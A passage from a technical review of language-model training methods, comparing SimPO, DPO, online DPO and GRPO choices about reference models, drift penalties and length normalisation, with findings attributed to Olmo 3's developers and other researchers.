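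The experiments used ordinary RL with an entropy bonus, so they are a reason for caution about using SimPO's principle online, but they don't test SimPO itself. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works offline because the dataset and the fixed margin limit how far training can go. In support, they found that the reference model's average margin in each batch stayed within a narrow range during DPO training, much like a constant γ. But a batch average can hide large differences between pairs, and these can be very large for long traces of unequal length.

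RL for reasoning may be less exposed to the problem. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty for drift from Olmo 3's RL stage, as other developers have done, and saw neither overoptimisation nor instability. They added no entropy bonus, and most of their rewards came from automatic checks, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues also used automatic checks, but when they ran online DPO on mathematics with a fixed reference model, the answers became very short and accuracy fell. Regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy made this less likely. In both cases, training on mathematics worked without tying the model to its starting point.

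Some developers have also dropped per-answer length normalisation from RL. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, as SimPO does. Lanchantin and colleagues found this less stable and left it out, because the division weakens the updates from long answers and can bias the model towards short ones. Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, divide by the total number of tokens in the batch instead, so that every token counts equally. Olmo 3 averages over each answer and keeps a reference model during preference training, but does neither during RL.
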